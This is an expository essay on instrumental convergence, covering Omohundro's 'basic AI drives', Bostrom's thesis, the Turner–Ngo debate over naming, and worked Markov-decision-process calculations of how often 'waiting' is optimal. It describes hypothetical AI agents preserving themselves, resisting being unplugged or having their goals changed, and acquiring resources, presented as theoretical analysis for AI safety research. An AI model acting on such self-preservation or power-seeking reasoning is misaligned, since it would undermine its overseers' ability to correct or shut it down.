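# Robust, Ubiquitous or Convergent Instrumentality: Naming and Defining Subgoals That Recur Across Objectives

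## Why different objectives can favour the same intermediate steps

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will often find the same intermediate steps useful. A shoe company and a vaccination charity have different purposes, but both need money, staff and premises. If the idea is right, people can predict something about how a capable AI system will behave before they know its goal. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), conjectured that advanced systems of any design would share certain tendencies, such as protecting themselves and gathering resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), gave the idea its usual name and its most quoted wording. Later writers have suggested other names, including "robust instrumentality" and "ubiquitous instrumentality". A neutral label is *recurrence claim*,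 meaning any claim that an action or subgoal is useful for many different objectives.

### Final and instrumental goals

Philosophers separate what an agent values for its own sake from what it values only as a means. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) explains that a thing has final value when it is valuable "for its own sake" and not for the sake of something else. An agent's final goal, or objective, is whatever it values for its own sake. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines an action as instrumental to an objective when it helps achieve that objective.

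Whether an action helps depends on the facts as well as on the objective. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, gives the example of an umbrella. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put it up unless it is full of holes, while someone who wants to get wet has no such reason.

The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and only a means for another. Most people value their own survival for itself. A designer could build an artificial agent that does not, but Bostrom argues that such an agent would still have reason, under a fairly wide range of conditions, to stay in existence so that it could keep working towards its goal. The wiki article *Instrumental convergence* makes the same point with air travel. Airline passengers buy tickets because they want to go somewhere, not because they have an independent urge to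 buy tickets.

The same article compares a machine that makes diamonds with a machine that makes paperclips. The products have almost nothing in common, and a diamond might contain no iron. But making either one takes energy, and the most efficient way to move energy probably does not depend much on the product. The two plans therefore overlap in their early steps. Turner and colleagues mention another example from Atari games, where keeping the character alive helps both a player that aims to finish the game and one that aims only to satisfy its curiosity, since death cuts both pursuits short.

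Philosophers used this reasoning long before anyone applied it to machines. Sharadin finds it in Kant and John Rawls. On a common reading of Kant's argument for helping others, people of limited powers will sometimes need help whatever they are trying to do, so each has reason to want a world in which people are disposed to give it. Rawls's "primary goods" are things a rational and reasonable person would want whatever else they think makes a life good. These arguments led to comforting conclusions about cooperation and justice, unlike the argument about artificial agents.

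### Omohundro's basic drives

Omohundro's standard example is a robot that plays chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot's utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. A future in which somebody has unplugged the robot contains no chess, so it scores very low. A robot that chooses the action with the highest expected score will therefore act to prevent the unplugging, although its utility function contains no term for survival. It also has reason to get money, which would buy chess books and tutors. And it would resist being made to care about checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

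Omohundro's 2008 paper presents such tendencies as a general feature of advanced AI. It lists drives to self-improve, to have clear goals and act rationally, to protect the utility function and the system itself, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro calls them drives because they are "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He claims that building a system without them would take deliberate work, not that it would be impossible.

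In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reduces each drive to a conditional. If your goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help you play better chess, then you should try to get more resources. The same inference holds for any other goal that more resources would help you achieve. Whether they would help depends on how the world works, and the reach of the conjecture depends on how many goals they would help with. Omohundro says they would help with almost any simple goal.

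Omohundro allows exceptions, such as the "perverse" goal of turning oneself off, which self-protection does not help to achieve. In a March 2008 talk, which he published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described three cases in which a system would have reason to alter its own utility function. In the first, the utility function counts how long the function stored inside the system has the value zero, so the system can score well by overwriting the stored function. In the second, a system deletes parts of a large utility function that it never expects to use. In the third, it adds a preference for retaliation and lets its rivals see the change, to deter them from attacking. Omohundro treats the first two cases as unlikely in practice and regards goals like self-shutdown as irrelevant to most real systems. He may well be right about the systems that people are likely to build. But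 this is a judgement about which goals deserve attention, and the talk gives no method for counting goals to support its statement that resources help with "almost all goals".

### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom credits Omohundro with pioneering the topic but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might sometimes resist. He notes that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would interfere with much else they care about, yet nobody would say that humans have a drive to file tax returns. He uses the term convergent instrumental *values* instead, and discusses five kinds: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

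Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that one can identify several instrumental values whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized for a wide range ...". He concludes that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

The sentence makes a claim about final goals and a claim about situations. Testing the first means holding the situation fixed and varying the goal, for example by asking whether money would help an agent in a given position to calculate digits of pi, make paperclips, or count the grains of sand on a beach. Testing the second means holding the goal fixed and varying the situation. A step could do well on the first test and badly on the second. Bostrom's qualifications mostly concern situations, which can change a step's usefulness even if the agent's final goal stays the same. An agent with reliable expert advisers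 may have little need of more intelligence, and an agent that arrives after rivals have secured all the accessible resources may have nothing left to acquire.

The strength of the claim also varies within the paper. The sentence that introduces the thesis refers to goals that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue, but the thesis itself uses "many". The abstract omits situations and states without qualification that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Turner and colleagues quote the thesis as ending with "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". None of these versions gives a number, so a reader cannot tell whether "a wide range" means most goals or just many.

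Bostrom argues that agents are likely to pursue what would help them achieve their goals, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons and so to act on them. But an agent can recognise that something would help and still have good reason not to do it. *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a traveller who could get to San Francisco with a $20,000 plane ticket. The ticket helps compared with staying at home, but it is a poor choice if somebody else is selling one for $400. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have more than one goal. Money would serve many of his, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. He therefore splits Bostrom's sentence into a claim about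 what would help realise goals and a claim about what agents will pursue, and treats the second as harder to establish.

### An environment small enough to calculate

To make an exact claim that a subgoal recurs across objectives, one must describe the situation separately from the objective and define the best choice, in addition to the looser notion of a helpful one. The usual tool is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI that studies how agents can learn from rewards.

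An MDP breaks a problem into steps. At each step the agent is in some *state*, a full description of its situation, and chooses an *action*. *Transition* probabilities then determine how likely each possible next state is. They depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects the future.

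A *reward function* specifies the objective. In the version that Turner and colleagues use, it assigns each state a number for how good it is to be there. Rewards should express what the designer ultimately wants and leave the means to the agent. The textbook chapter gives the example of a chess program, which should be rewarded for winning but not for capturing pieces. If captures were rewarded, the program might learn to make them even when doing so loses the game. In the philosophical terms used earlier, the reward function specifies the final goal, and capturing pieces matters only as far as it helps achieve that goal.

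A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The *discount rate*, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts: the agent multiplies a reward one step away by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. When γ is near 0, almost nothing beyond the next step matters, and the distant future gains weight as γ approaches 1. An *optimal policy* earns the most discounted reward, on average if the transitions involve chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that at least one optimal policy exists when there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1. A single policy can be best from every state.

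The most useful feature of this model for studying recurrence claims is that it separates the situation from the reward function. Turner and colleagues begin with what they call a rewardless MDP, which describes the situation using only states, actions and transitions. One can then hold the situation fixed and try different reward functions.

The *waiting environment* is a small example with five states: start, wait, candy, chocolate and hug. From start, the agent can go to candy or wait. From wait, it can go to chocolate or hug. Every action leads to its destination with certainty, and an agent that enters candy, chocolate or hug stays there permanently. The agent can therefore reach candy directly from start, but it must spend one step in wait before it can reach chocolate or hug.

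Suppose that the reward function gives 0.6 to candy, 0.9 to chocolate, 0.3 to a hug and 0 to waiting, and that γ is 0.9. The reward at start is the same whatever the agent does next, so it can drop out of the comparison. An agent that takes candy collects 0.6 at every step from the first onwards:

0.6 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.6 × 9 = 5.4

An agent that waits collects nothing at the first step, and if it then takes chocolate it collects 0.9 at every step from the second onwards:

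0.9 × (0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29

Waiting and then taking the hug comes to 0.3 × 8.1, or 2.43. The best course is to wait and then take chocolate. Waiting is purely instrumental here, because the wait state has no reward of its own and the agent waits only to reach something else.

The environment and discount rate are the same in every row of the table, and only the assignment of rewards changes. The first row repeats the case just worked. Relative to that row, the second swaps the rewards of candy and chocolate, and the third swaps those of chocolate and hug.

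| Rewards (waiting always 0) | Candy | Wait, then chocolate | Wait, then hug | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| candy 0.6, chocolate 0.9, hug 0.3 | 5.4 | 7.29 | 2.43 | wait |
| candy 0.9, chocolate 0.6, hug 0.3 | 8.1 | 4.86 | 2.43 | candy |
| candy 0.6, chocolate 0.3, hug 0.9 | 5.4 | 2.43 | 7.29 | wait |

Agents with the first and third objectives want different things and end up in different places, but both start by waiting. An agent with the second objective gains nothing by waiting. The best first move also depends on the discount rate γ. With the first set of rewards, waiting is best only when γ is above two thirds. At γ = 0.5, candy yields a total of 0.6 and waiting for chocolate yields 0.45, so a less patient agent with the same rewards would take the candy.

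The fact that two of the three rows favour waiting is not evidence that waiting is generally better, because a different choice of rows could have produced any fraction. There are infinitely many ways to assign numbers to these five states, and some of them favour candy. The claim that waiting helps with many objectives therefore needs to be made more precise.

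## What the names convergent, robust and ubiquitous each say

Anyone who claims that waiting helps with many objectives has to decide what varies from case to case and what stays the same. That decision was central to a dispute about terminology. In late 2020 the AI researcher Alex Turner, who led the work on optimal policies, proposed replacing "instrumental convergence" with "robust instrumentality". The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in early 2021, in the comments on his post *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, that the new name was as misleading as the old one. Turner later withdrew the proposal, but the exchange showed that people use one name for several different claims.

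### Critch's question

Turner's informal account of his theorems, now titled *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, first appeared in 2019 on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers post. In the work behind it, an action counted as instrumentally convergent, roughly, if it was probably optimal for a randomly drawn reward function. Andrew Critch, a UC Berkeley researcher and one of Turner's co-authors on the paper, said "there is no limiting process" and "optimal policies just are," and asked him what was converging.

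In mathematics, a sequence converges when its terms settle ever closer to a limit, and in machine learning, a training run converges when further training stops changing the result much. Turner's definition involves neither. The environment, the reward function and the discount rate together determine which policies are optimal, whether or not any agent learns them. For example, in the waiting environment, with a discount rate of 0.9 and rewards of 0.6 for candy, 0.9 for chocolate and 0.3 for a hug, waiting is the best first move.

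The theory does contain a limit, but it describes an agent becoming more patient, not different objectives coming together. Turner and colleagues define optimal behaviour at a discount rate of exactly 1 as the limit of optimal behaviour as the rate approaches 1. At a rate of 0.9, one can ask which first move suits the most objectives without taking any limit.

"Converge" also has an everyday sense that requires no limit, as when several roads converge on a town. Biologists speak of convergent evolution when similar features, such as flight, evolve independently. Turner and colleagues cite this as a precedent, along with turnpike theory, a branch of economics that studies why certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal. They also mention computer vision networks, which reliably learn to detect edges. Bostrom uses the word in the everyday sense, for values that help with many different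 goals. In the waiting environment, the paths of an agent that wants chocolate and an agent that wants a hug converge because both have to pass through the wait state. Critch was right that nothing in Turner's definition approaches a limit, but the word doesn't require a limit as Bostrom uses it.

Some statements of the thesis, however, do describe a process. When Turner redrafted the introduction to his paper, he described the thesis as the claim that agents with many different goals, given time to learn and plan, will eventually converge on certain common patterns of behaviour. Here, the behaviour of learning agents converges over time. Turner then quoted Bostrom's formulation and remarked that it does not mention limits or converging processes. The two claims are different, because waiting could be the best first move for most objectives even if most learning agents never discovered it.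 Learning agents could also all pick up a habit of waiting that served few of their objectives.

### From "instrumentally robust" to "robustly instrumental"

Turner accepted Critch's criticism and looked for a word for what his definition did capture, which is that an action stays useful when the goal changes. He first considered "instrumentally robust", but rejected it because a reader could take it to mean that the agent is being robust for instrumental reasons. A robot that armours itself so that it can keep working would fit that description, whether or not armour helps with any other goal. Turner settled on "robustly instrumental", in which "robustly" describes the action's usefulness.

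The redrafted introduction defined an action as robustly instrumental if it was instrumental to many objectives, and suggested that Bostrom's thesis "might more aptly be called the robust instrumentality thesis". Turner also put the new name in the title of his LessWrong post, which he was rewriting for the forum's review of posts from 2019. He acknowledged that many people had got used to "instrumental convergence" and that the term had its own Wikipedia article, but he thought that if there was ever a time to switch, it was then.

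Turner supported the definition by pointing out that a sceptic, Tony Zador, had reasoned similarly. In a debate about instrumental convergence, Zador had argued that killing all humans was unlikely to be an optimal strategy because the set of scenarios in which it would be optimal was "probably close to a set of measure 0", meaning a negligible share of them. Turner read this as an estimate of how often an action is optimal across the objectives and circumstances Zador expected. That reading is fair, but a scenario includes both what the agent wants and the situation it faces. An action could be optimal in few scenarios because few objectives favour it, or because the agent rarely has the opportunity to take it. Calling an action "convergent" or "robust" doesn't show which of these a speaker means.

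### Ngo's objections to "robust"

Ngo argued in a post that safety researchers should separate claims about how training produces an AI system from claims about what the finished system does. Ngo restated the instrumental convergence thesis as a claim about training but kept the word "convergence". Turner commented that many things may converge during training, so an outsider would not know which one the name referred to. He added that the word might suggest that instrumental incentives persist in the limit of training, which may be false. He recommended "robust instrumentality" instead.

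Ngo replied that "robust" was no better, because people do not usually define that word by the results of training in many different environments either. Turner asked him to elaborate, saying that "robust" seemed a natural word for something that holds up across different environments and changes to an AI's initial design, such as a different objective function.

One of Ngo's two complaints about ambiguity in reply was that "robust" could describe either a trait or how the trait came about. His example was the sentence "life on earth is very robust". Most people would take it to mean that life, now that it exists, would be hard to wipe out. Few would take it to mean that life would probably have arisen under a wide range of initial conditions. Turner needed the second, less natural reading, because he wanted to say that many different objectives would have made the same action useful, not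 that an agent already taking the action would be hard to stop.

The two readings lead to different questions in the waiting environment. An engineer might ask whether a chocolate-seeking agent would still wait if somebody briefly blocked the way to waiting, or offered it slightly more candy. This question is about how firmly one agent holds to its course. To find out whether waiting is useful for many objectives, the engineer would have to consider agents that do not want chocolate. An agent could hold very firmly to waiting even if waiting were useful for hardly any other objective.

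Ngo also objected to the noun "instrumentality" because it more naturally suggests, in Ngo's view, a general tendency to reason about means and ends. Bostrom makes the stronger claim that *particular* instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, usually emerge in intelligent agents. Suppose candy is worth 0.9, chocolate 0.6 and a hug 0.3. An agent that compares the available routes and takes the candy has reasoned about means just as well as one that waits for chocolate. All such agents would reason instrumentally, even though only some of them waited.

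This complaint has less force against the adjective. A writer who calls something robustly instrumental has to name it, as in "*waiting* is robustly instrumental." The noun phrase "robust instrumentality" can stand alone, and then the reader can't tell which action or subgoal recurs.

Turner responded that the various theses might need different names. He still thought "robust instrumentality" basically correct for optimal actions, because they do not emerge: "optimal actions just are". Critch had made the same point, and Turner now used it to defend the new name. He agreed that the term did not suit conjectures about what training produces, especially when the result has nothing to do with goals. For example, he doubted that it made sense to call edge detectors robustly instrumental for a network. In an earlier comment he had suggested separate labels, such as "robust instrumentality thesis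 (optimality)" for claims about optimal behaviour and "robust instrumentality thesis (training)" for claims about trained systems. For precise work in Markov decision processes, he preferred his formal measures to any of these phrases, and he regarded "robust instrumentality" as an informal name.

The reply addresses emergence but doesn't explain "robust". If optimal actions simply are optimal, they can be robust only by staying optimal when something changes, so we need to specify the change. Ngo pressed this point in his next comment, saying that he usually took "robust" to mean something like "stable under perturbations". Changing the environment and then looking up the new optimal policy seemed to him an unnatural kind of perturbation. He thought most people in machine learning would sooner imagine perturbing an agent's inputs or state and checking whether it still behaved instrumentally.

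Turner explained that he instead meant to hold the environment fixed and ask whether an action at a given state had a high probability of being optimal across reward functions. The misunderstanding was an easy one to make, because Turner's own earlier comment had mentioned robustness to the choice of environment as well as to the objective. Ngo's post also follows a common usage in reinforcement learning in which the environment supplies the agent with both observations and rewards, so replacing the reward function changes the environment. Turner's formalism treats rewards as separate from the environment. The two may have disagreed more about what to call the thing Turner was varying than about what it was.

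### "Ubiquitous", "attractive" and the return to "convergent"

In the same comment, Ngo suggested that "ubiquitous instrumentality" might be more accurate, although he did not find the name very pleasing. "Ubiquitous" has an advantage over "robust" because it describes how widely something is spread, which is what a recurrence claim is about. It does not suggest that an existing agent has survived a disturbance, as "robust" does, or that a process tends to a limit, as "convergent" does.

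But "ubiquitous" means present everywhere, and Bostrom's thesis is about "a wide range" of goals. Elsewhere in the discussion, when another commenter wrote that the "vast majority" of possible minds would lead to disaster, Ngo himself called the phrase misleading, because Bostrom had written only of a wide range and nobody had justified the leap to a vast majority. (He conceded in another comment that Bostrom uses stronger language just before stating the thesis.) A reader who met "ubiquitous instrumentality" without this background could reasonably expect a stronger claim than Bostrom's. The suggestion also keeps the noun that Ngo had criticised, so if "instrumentality" naturally means instrumental reasoning in general, the new term would mean that instrumental reasoning is everywhere.

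Turner mentioned that he had considered the name "attractive instrumentality" a few days earlier. He was thinking of an attractor, which in dynamical systems is a state, or set of states, that a system tends towards from many different starting points. On this picture, certain subgoals are attractors while an agent is forming its plans. Turner saw that most readers would take "attractive" to mean appealing. The metaphor otherwise suits a planner that revises its plans step by step, because that process can tend towards a subgoal. It fits Turner's definition less well, because the definition concerns which actions are optimal and applies in the same way to an agent that never plans and looks up its next move in a table.

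Turner and Ngo also disagreed about how hard it would be to change the name. Turner thought the difficulty depended on how well established the old name was and how many people would have to change their habits. He noted that alignment researchers had moved without much trouble from "optimization daemons" to "mesa-optimizers", two names for learned systems that themselves carry out optimisation. If researchers agreed that "robust instrumentality" was clearer, he guessed, the change could be complete in alignment circles within a year or two. Ngo thought the comparison misjudged the difficulty. "Optimization daemon" had been a niche working label, whereas Bostrom had been very widely read, and changing one of his core terms would confuse many people for some time. Ngo agreed that the original term was flawed and promised to look out for alternatives, but he did not think "robust instrumentality"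 was clear enough to justify the trouble.

Turner was right about how hard the change would be. The proposal did not catch on, and by 2022 he had given up on "robustly instrumental". He removed the explanatory note from his post and returned to the older vocabulary, except that he now prefers "convergently instrumental" to "instrumentally convergent". He means that the instrumentality is convergent "in some sense", not that the agent is convergent for instrumental reasons. He had rejected "instrumentally robust" for the same reason. In the published version of the paper, which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, Turner and colleagues also describe actions that are instrumental to a range of objectives as convergently instrumental.

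Some writers have not adopted even this change in word order. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, calls power an "instrumentally convergent goal". The phrase is less awkward there than Turner's complaint would suggest, because it describes a goal and not an agent. A goal can be convergent as an instrument, just as a tool can be popular as a gift. Thorstad takes the phrase to mean, roughly, that power helps many kinds of *agent* get what they want, and that they will therefore seek it. Agents differ in their abilities and circumstances as well as their objectives, so this wording covers more kinds of variation than Turner's definition does.

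Bostrom's own term, "instrumental convergence", is also still in use. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) lists it as a keyword and explains it as the result that sufficiently capable goal-directed agents "converge on a common set of instrumental sub-goals" whatever their final goal. Critch's question about Turner's first draft applies here too, because the sentence could mean that agents come to share these subgoals as they become more capable, or only that the same subgoals serve them all. The term has survived because people know it, though it is still ambiguous.

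### Robust to what?

Ngo's demand to state the perturbation applies to all three names. The exchange contains at least four possible perturbations, and each raises a different question about the waiting environment.

| What changes | What stays the same | Question about waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | The environment and the discount rate | For which reward functions is waiting the best first move? |
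| The environment | The reward function and the discount rate | In which environments does an agent with this objective do best by waiting? |
| The agent's inputs or state | The agent's policy | Does the agent still wait if its sensor is wrong or somebody moves it? |
| The training run | The learning method and the training rewards | Do agents from separate runs all learn to wait? |

Turner's meaning corresponds to the top row. If the reward for waiting stays at 0, the rewards 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 can be assigned to candy, chocolate and the hug in six ways. At a discount rate of 0.9, candy is the best choice in the two cases where its reward is 0.9, and waiting is best in the other four. Deciding whether these six hand-picked reward functions can represent all possible objectives would require a definition of the probability that an action is optimal. But this is the right kind of calculation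 for Turner's meaning, because it compares agents with different objectives in the same environment.

The answer depends on the discount rate. At a rate of 0.5, an agent offered candy worth 0.6 no longer waits for something worth 0.9, so waiting is best only in the two cases where candy is worth 0.3. Below a rate of one third, waiting is not best in any of the six cases. Turner and colleagues treat the discount rate as separate from the reward function in their formal model. Someone who counted patience among the things an agent wants would have to vary it along with the rewards, and would find waiting less widely useful than the count at 0.9 suggests.

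Even with the objective fixed, changing the environment can change whether the agent should wait. If candy is worth 0.6, chocolate 0.9 and a hug 0.3, with a discount rate of 0.9, waiting for chocolate earns 7.29 in total and candy earns 5.4. If the agent has to wait two steps before it can reach chocolate, the total for chocolate falls to about 6.56. With three steps it is about 5.90, still more than candy. With four it is about 5.31, so the agent should take the candy. Waiting is also pointless if a path leads straight from the start to chocolate, because taking that path earns 8.1, more than the agent could get by waiting. But if somebody closes the path to candy, the agent has to wait whatever its objective, because no other move remains.

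These results concern the "wide range of situations" part of Bostrom's thesis. An action can pass this test and fail Turner's, or the reverse. For example, waiting is still the right move for this chocolate-seeking agent with a threefold delay, but it is the wrong move even with the shortest delay for an agent that values candy at 0.9 and chocolate at 0.6.

Varying the environment also raises a difficulty that varying the objective does not. A reward function defined on five states gives no value for a sixth. In the example of the longer delay, the extra waiting states had a reward of 0, like the original waiting state. That seems a natural way to keep the objective the same, but it assumes something about what the agent wants. An agent that enjoyed the extra waiting states might prefer a long delay. To vary the environment alone, one can keep the same states and change only the transitions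 between them, or define the objective in terms that already cover the new states.

Disturbing the agent's inputs or state, the reading Ngo thought most natural in machine learning, gives stranger results. Suppose the agent acts by pressing one of two buttons. At the start, the left button leads to candy and the right to wait. At wait, the left button leads to chocolate and the right to the hug. An agent that wants chocolate most therefore learns to press right at the start and left at wait. If a faulty sensor then reports "wait" while the agent is still at the start, the agent presses left and gets candy.

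An agent that wants the hug most presses right in both places, so the same fault makes no difference, and it goes on to wait. If an engineer swaps the chocolate and hug buttons and both agents adjust, the results reverse. The chocolate-seeking agent now waits despite the faulty sensor, and the hug-seeking agent gets candy. Waiting is useful for the same objectives in both versions. The swap only changed whether a mistaken agent happened to press the button it needed. Robustness to bad inputs matters greatly for safety, but it is a property of a particular policy and has little to do with how many objectives an action serves.

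Moving the agent without deceiving it is less informative still. If somebody moves a candy-seeking agent from the start to the wait state, its optimal policy already specifies the best choice from there, which is chocolate if the agent prefers chocolate to the hug. A policy that is optimal from every state passes this test by definition, so the result is the same whether the agent's best first move is to wait or to take candy.

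Suppose a simple learner is trained on the chocolate-seeking agent's rewards. It tries candy once and waiting once, choosing at random between chocolate and the hug after it waits, and then repeats whichever course earned more. If it chose chocolate, waiting earned 7.29 and candy 5.4, so it settles on waiting. If it chose the hug, waiting earned only 2.43, so it settles on candy. Half the runs therefore produce an agent that waits, although waiting is the optimal first move in all of them. A learner that tried all three courses before settling would wait every time.

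Critch's question has two answers in this example. Each run converges in that the learner's behaviour stops changing, but the runs do not all settle on the same behaviour. A claim that trained systems tend to acquire some subgoal requires different runs to converge on the same behaviour, and it may also need to cover different training environments, as Ngo's "training goal convergence thesis" does. Facts about the optimal action do not establish this convergence without further facts about the learner.

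### Small and wholesale changes of objective

Turner's reading, in which only the objective changes, does not settle how far the objective may change. "Robust" often refers to small disturbances. An engineer who calls a design robust usually means only that it tolerates parts slightly out of size. For reward functions, we can calculate how much disturbance an optimal action tolerates. The result below follows from the definitions of reward and discounting and is not one of Turner's theorems.

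Suppose that an action beats every alternative by a margin of at least δ (delta), which means that the best discounted total available after taking it exceeds the best total available after any other action by δ or more. Now change the reward of every state by less than some amount ε (epsilon). Because later rewards count for less, the total for any course of action changes by less than

ε × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε / (1 − γ)

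In the worst case the favoured action loses nearly that much while its closest rival gains nearly that much. The gap between them therefore shrinks by less than 2ε/(1 − γ), and the action stays ahead as long as this is no more than δ. Rearranging gives the condition

ε ≤ δ(1 − γ) / 2

So if each reward changes by less than δ(1 − γ)/2, the action remains optimal.

With candy at 0.6, chocolate at 0.9, a hug at 0.3 and γ at 0.9, the margin in favour of waiting is 7.29 − 5.4 = 1.89. The bound is therefore 1.89 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.0945, and changing each of the five rewards by less than that leaves waiting as the best first move. The true limit in this environment is slightly higher, at 0.105, because the reward at the start is the same for every course of action and cancels out.

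If one action is strictly better than the rest, it is better by some positive margin δ, because the agent has only finitely many actions to compare. Every strictly optimal action is therefore robust to sufficiently small changes in the rewards. An optimal action can lack this robustness only if it ties with another. If candy were worth 0.81 instead of 0.6, it would earn 7.29, exactly as much as waiting for chocolate, and the slightest change in the rewards could make either choice better.

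This makes robustness to small changes nearly useless as a test of whether an action helps with many objectives. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward per step, so waiting for one step doesn't lower that average. Candy is worth 1.0, chocolate 0.9 and a hug 0.2. If every reward changes by less than 0.05, candy stays above 0.95 and chocolate stays below it, so taking candy is robust to small changes in this agent's objective. Yet candy is the best choice in only two of the six ways to assign these three rewards, and waiting is better in the other four.

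A larger margin also does not mean that more objectives favour the action. At γ = 0.9, an agent that values candy at 0.9, chocolate at 0.6 and a hug at 0.3 earns 8.1 from candy and at most 4.86 by waiting. Its margin of 3.24 lets it tolerate changes of up to 0.162 in each reward, while the agent that waits for chocolate can tolerate only 0.0945. Taking candy is therefore more robust to small disturbances, but waiting is best in four of the six ways of assigning those rewards.

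The size of a numerical change is also a poor guide to how much the objective has changed. Multiplying all the rewards by ten changes the numbers a lot, but the agent's ranking of courses of action stays the same because each one earns ten times as much as before. Adding the same constant to every state's reward doesn't affect the ranking either, because it raises every total equally. A much smaller change can reverse the ranking if two options are nearly tied. The bound on ε gives a guarantee for changes below it, but larger changes may or may not matter.

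A small change is hard to define for a trained neural network. Ngo's post raises this problem when discussing the claim that human values are fragile, so that a slight error in specifying them could be disastrous. During training, he writes, one can in principle measure an error as the difference between the reward the agent received and the reward that fully informed people would have given. After training, there is no good way to measure the distance between two goals as a network represents them. One could count a small shift in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as a small change. Ngo thinks such a shift is unlikely to make a fully aligned agent produce catastrophic outcomes. That would be reassuring about the stability of one trained agent, but it would not show which subgoals agents with quite different goals share.

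Finding that out requires wholesale changes of objective. The first agent wants chocolate most, with a reward of 0.9 for chocolate and 0.6 for candy. Swapping these rewards produces an agent that wants candy most. Each reward changes by 0.3, about three times the change under which the first agent's decision to wait is guaranteed to stay optimal, and waiting is no longer the best first move. Swapping the rewards for chocolate and the hug, 0.9 and 0.3, changes each by 0.6, but waiting remains optimal.

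## Computing how often an action is optimal

To turn hand-picked reassignments of reward into a single figure for waiting, one has to give every possible objective a weight. Turner and colleagues do this with a probability distribution over reward functions. They fix an environment, a state *s* and a discount rate γ, then draw a reward function *R* at random from a distribution *D*. The *optimality probability* of an action *a* is the probability that an agent with the reward function drawn could take *a* and still do as well as possible:

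P_D(s, a, γ) = the probability, for R drawn from D, that at least one optimal policy for R at discount rate γ takes a in state s

Optimality probability translates "instrumental to many objectives" almost word for word. Reward functions stand for objectives, a high probability stands for "many", and being optimal stands for being instrumental. Turner and colleagues suggest reading the distribution *D* as an observer's beliefs about the agent's reward function. It can also describe a population of agents, in which case the optimality probability is the share of them for whom the action is optimal.

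The third substitution is the loosest, because an action can help with an objective without being the best way to pursue it. Suppose somebody adds a button to the wait state that delivers chocolate or a hug on the toss of a coin. Every agent that prefers one of the two would rather press this button than be stuck with the one it likes less. But no such agent would choose it over going straight to its favourite, so when exact indifference has probability zero, the button's optimality probability is zero. The measure counts how often an action comes first and ignores how good it is when it comes second. (The same authors' other measure, POWER, averages how well an agent can do from a position.)

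### Ties

The words "at least one" in the definition matter when several actions are equally good. If every state has the same reward, every policy is optimal, so waiting and taking candy are each optimal with probability 1, and their probabilities add up to 2.

Less extreme cases are easy to construct. Suppose separate fair coin flips decide whether candy, wait, chocolate and hug are each worth 0 or 1, giving sixteen equally likely reward functions. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, waiting is optimal for eleven of them and candy for nine, with four ties counted in both totals. A writer could truthfully report that waiting is optimal for 69% of these reward functions, or that it is strictly better than candy for 44%. Splitting the ties evenly gives 56%.

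Ties of this kind disappear when rewards come from a continuous distribution. Two courses of action that lead to different patterns of visits tie only if the rewards satisfy a particular linear equation. The reward functions that satisfy it form a flat slice with no volume in the space of all reward functions. Turner and colleagues prove that a continuous distribution gives such a slice probability zero.

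Duplicate actions can still tie for optimal. If two buttons at the start both lead to wait, then whenever one is optimal the other is too, and adding up their probabilities of being optimal counts waiting twice. Turner and colleagues call actions equivalent at a state when they have the same transition probabilities there, and their diagrams show such actions only once.

### The waiting environment

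Earlier calculations gave the wait state a reward of 0. Suppose now that candy, wait, chocolate and hug each get a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, so that waiting itself may be pleasant or dull. Call these rewards C, W, K and H, and let M be the larger of K and H, since an agent that has waited will take whichever it likes better. Leaving out the reward at start, which is the same either way, the two totals are:

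candy: C × γ / (1 − γ)

wait: γW + M × γ² / (1 − γ)

Multiplying both by (1 − γ)/γ does not affect which is larger, and it leaves a simpler comparison. Waiting is optimal when

C ≤ (1 − γ)W + γM

The right-hand side is a weighted average of W and M, so it lies between 0 and 1. A uniform draw falls below a number y in that range with probability y, so the probability that waiting is optimal is the average value of the right-hand side.

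W averages 1/2. M is below a number m only if K and H both are, which has probability m². The density of M is therefore 2m, and its average is the integral of 2m² from 0 to 1, or 2/3. Putting these together gives

P(waiting is optimal) = (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6

The probability approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 0 and 2/3 as γ approaches 1. It is about 0.58 at γ = 0.5 and 0.65 at γ = 0.9. Candy is optimal with the remaining probability, 1/2 − γ/6. Turner and colleagues give the same expression, written as (3 − γ)/6, for the corresponding option in one of their examples.

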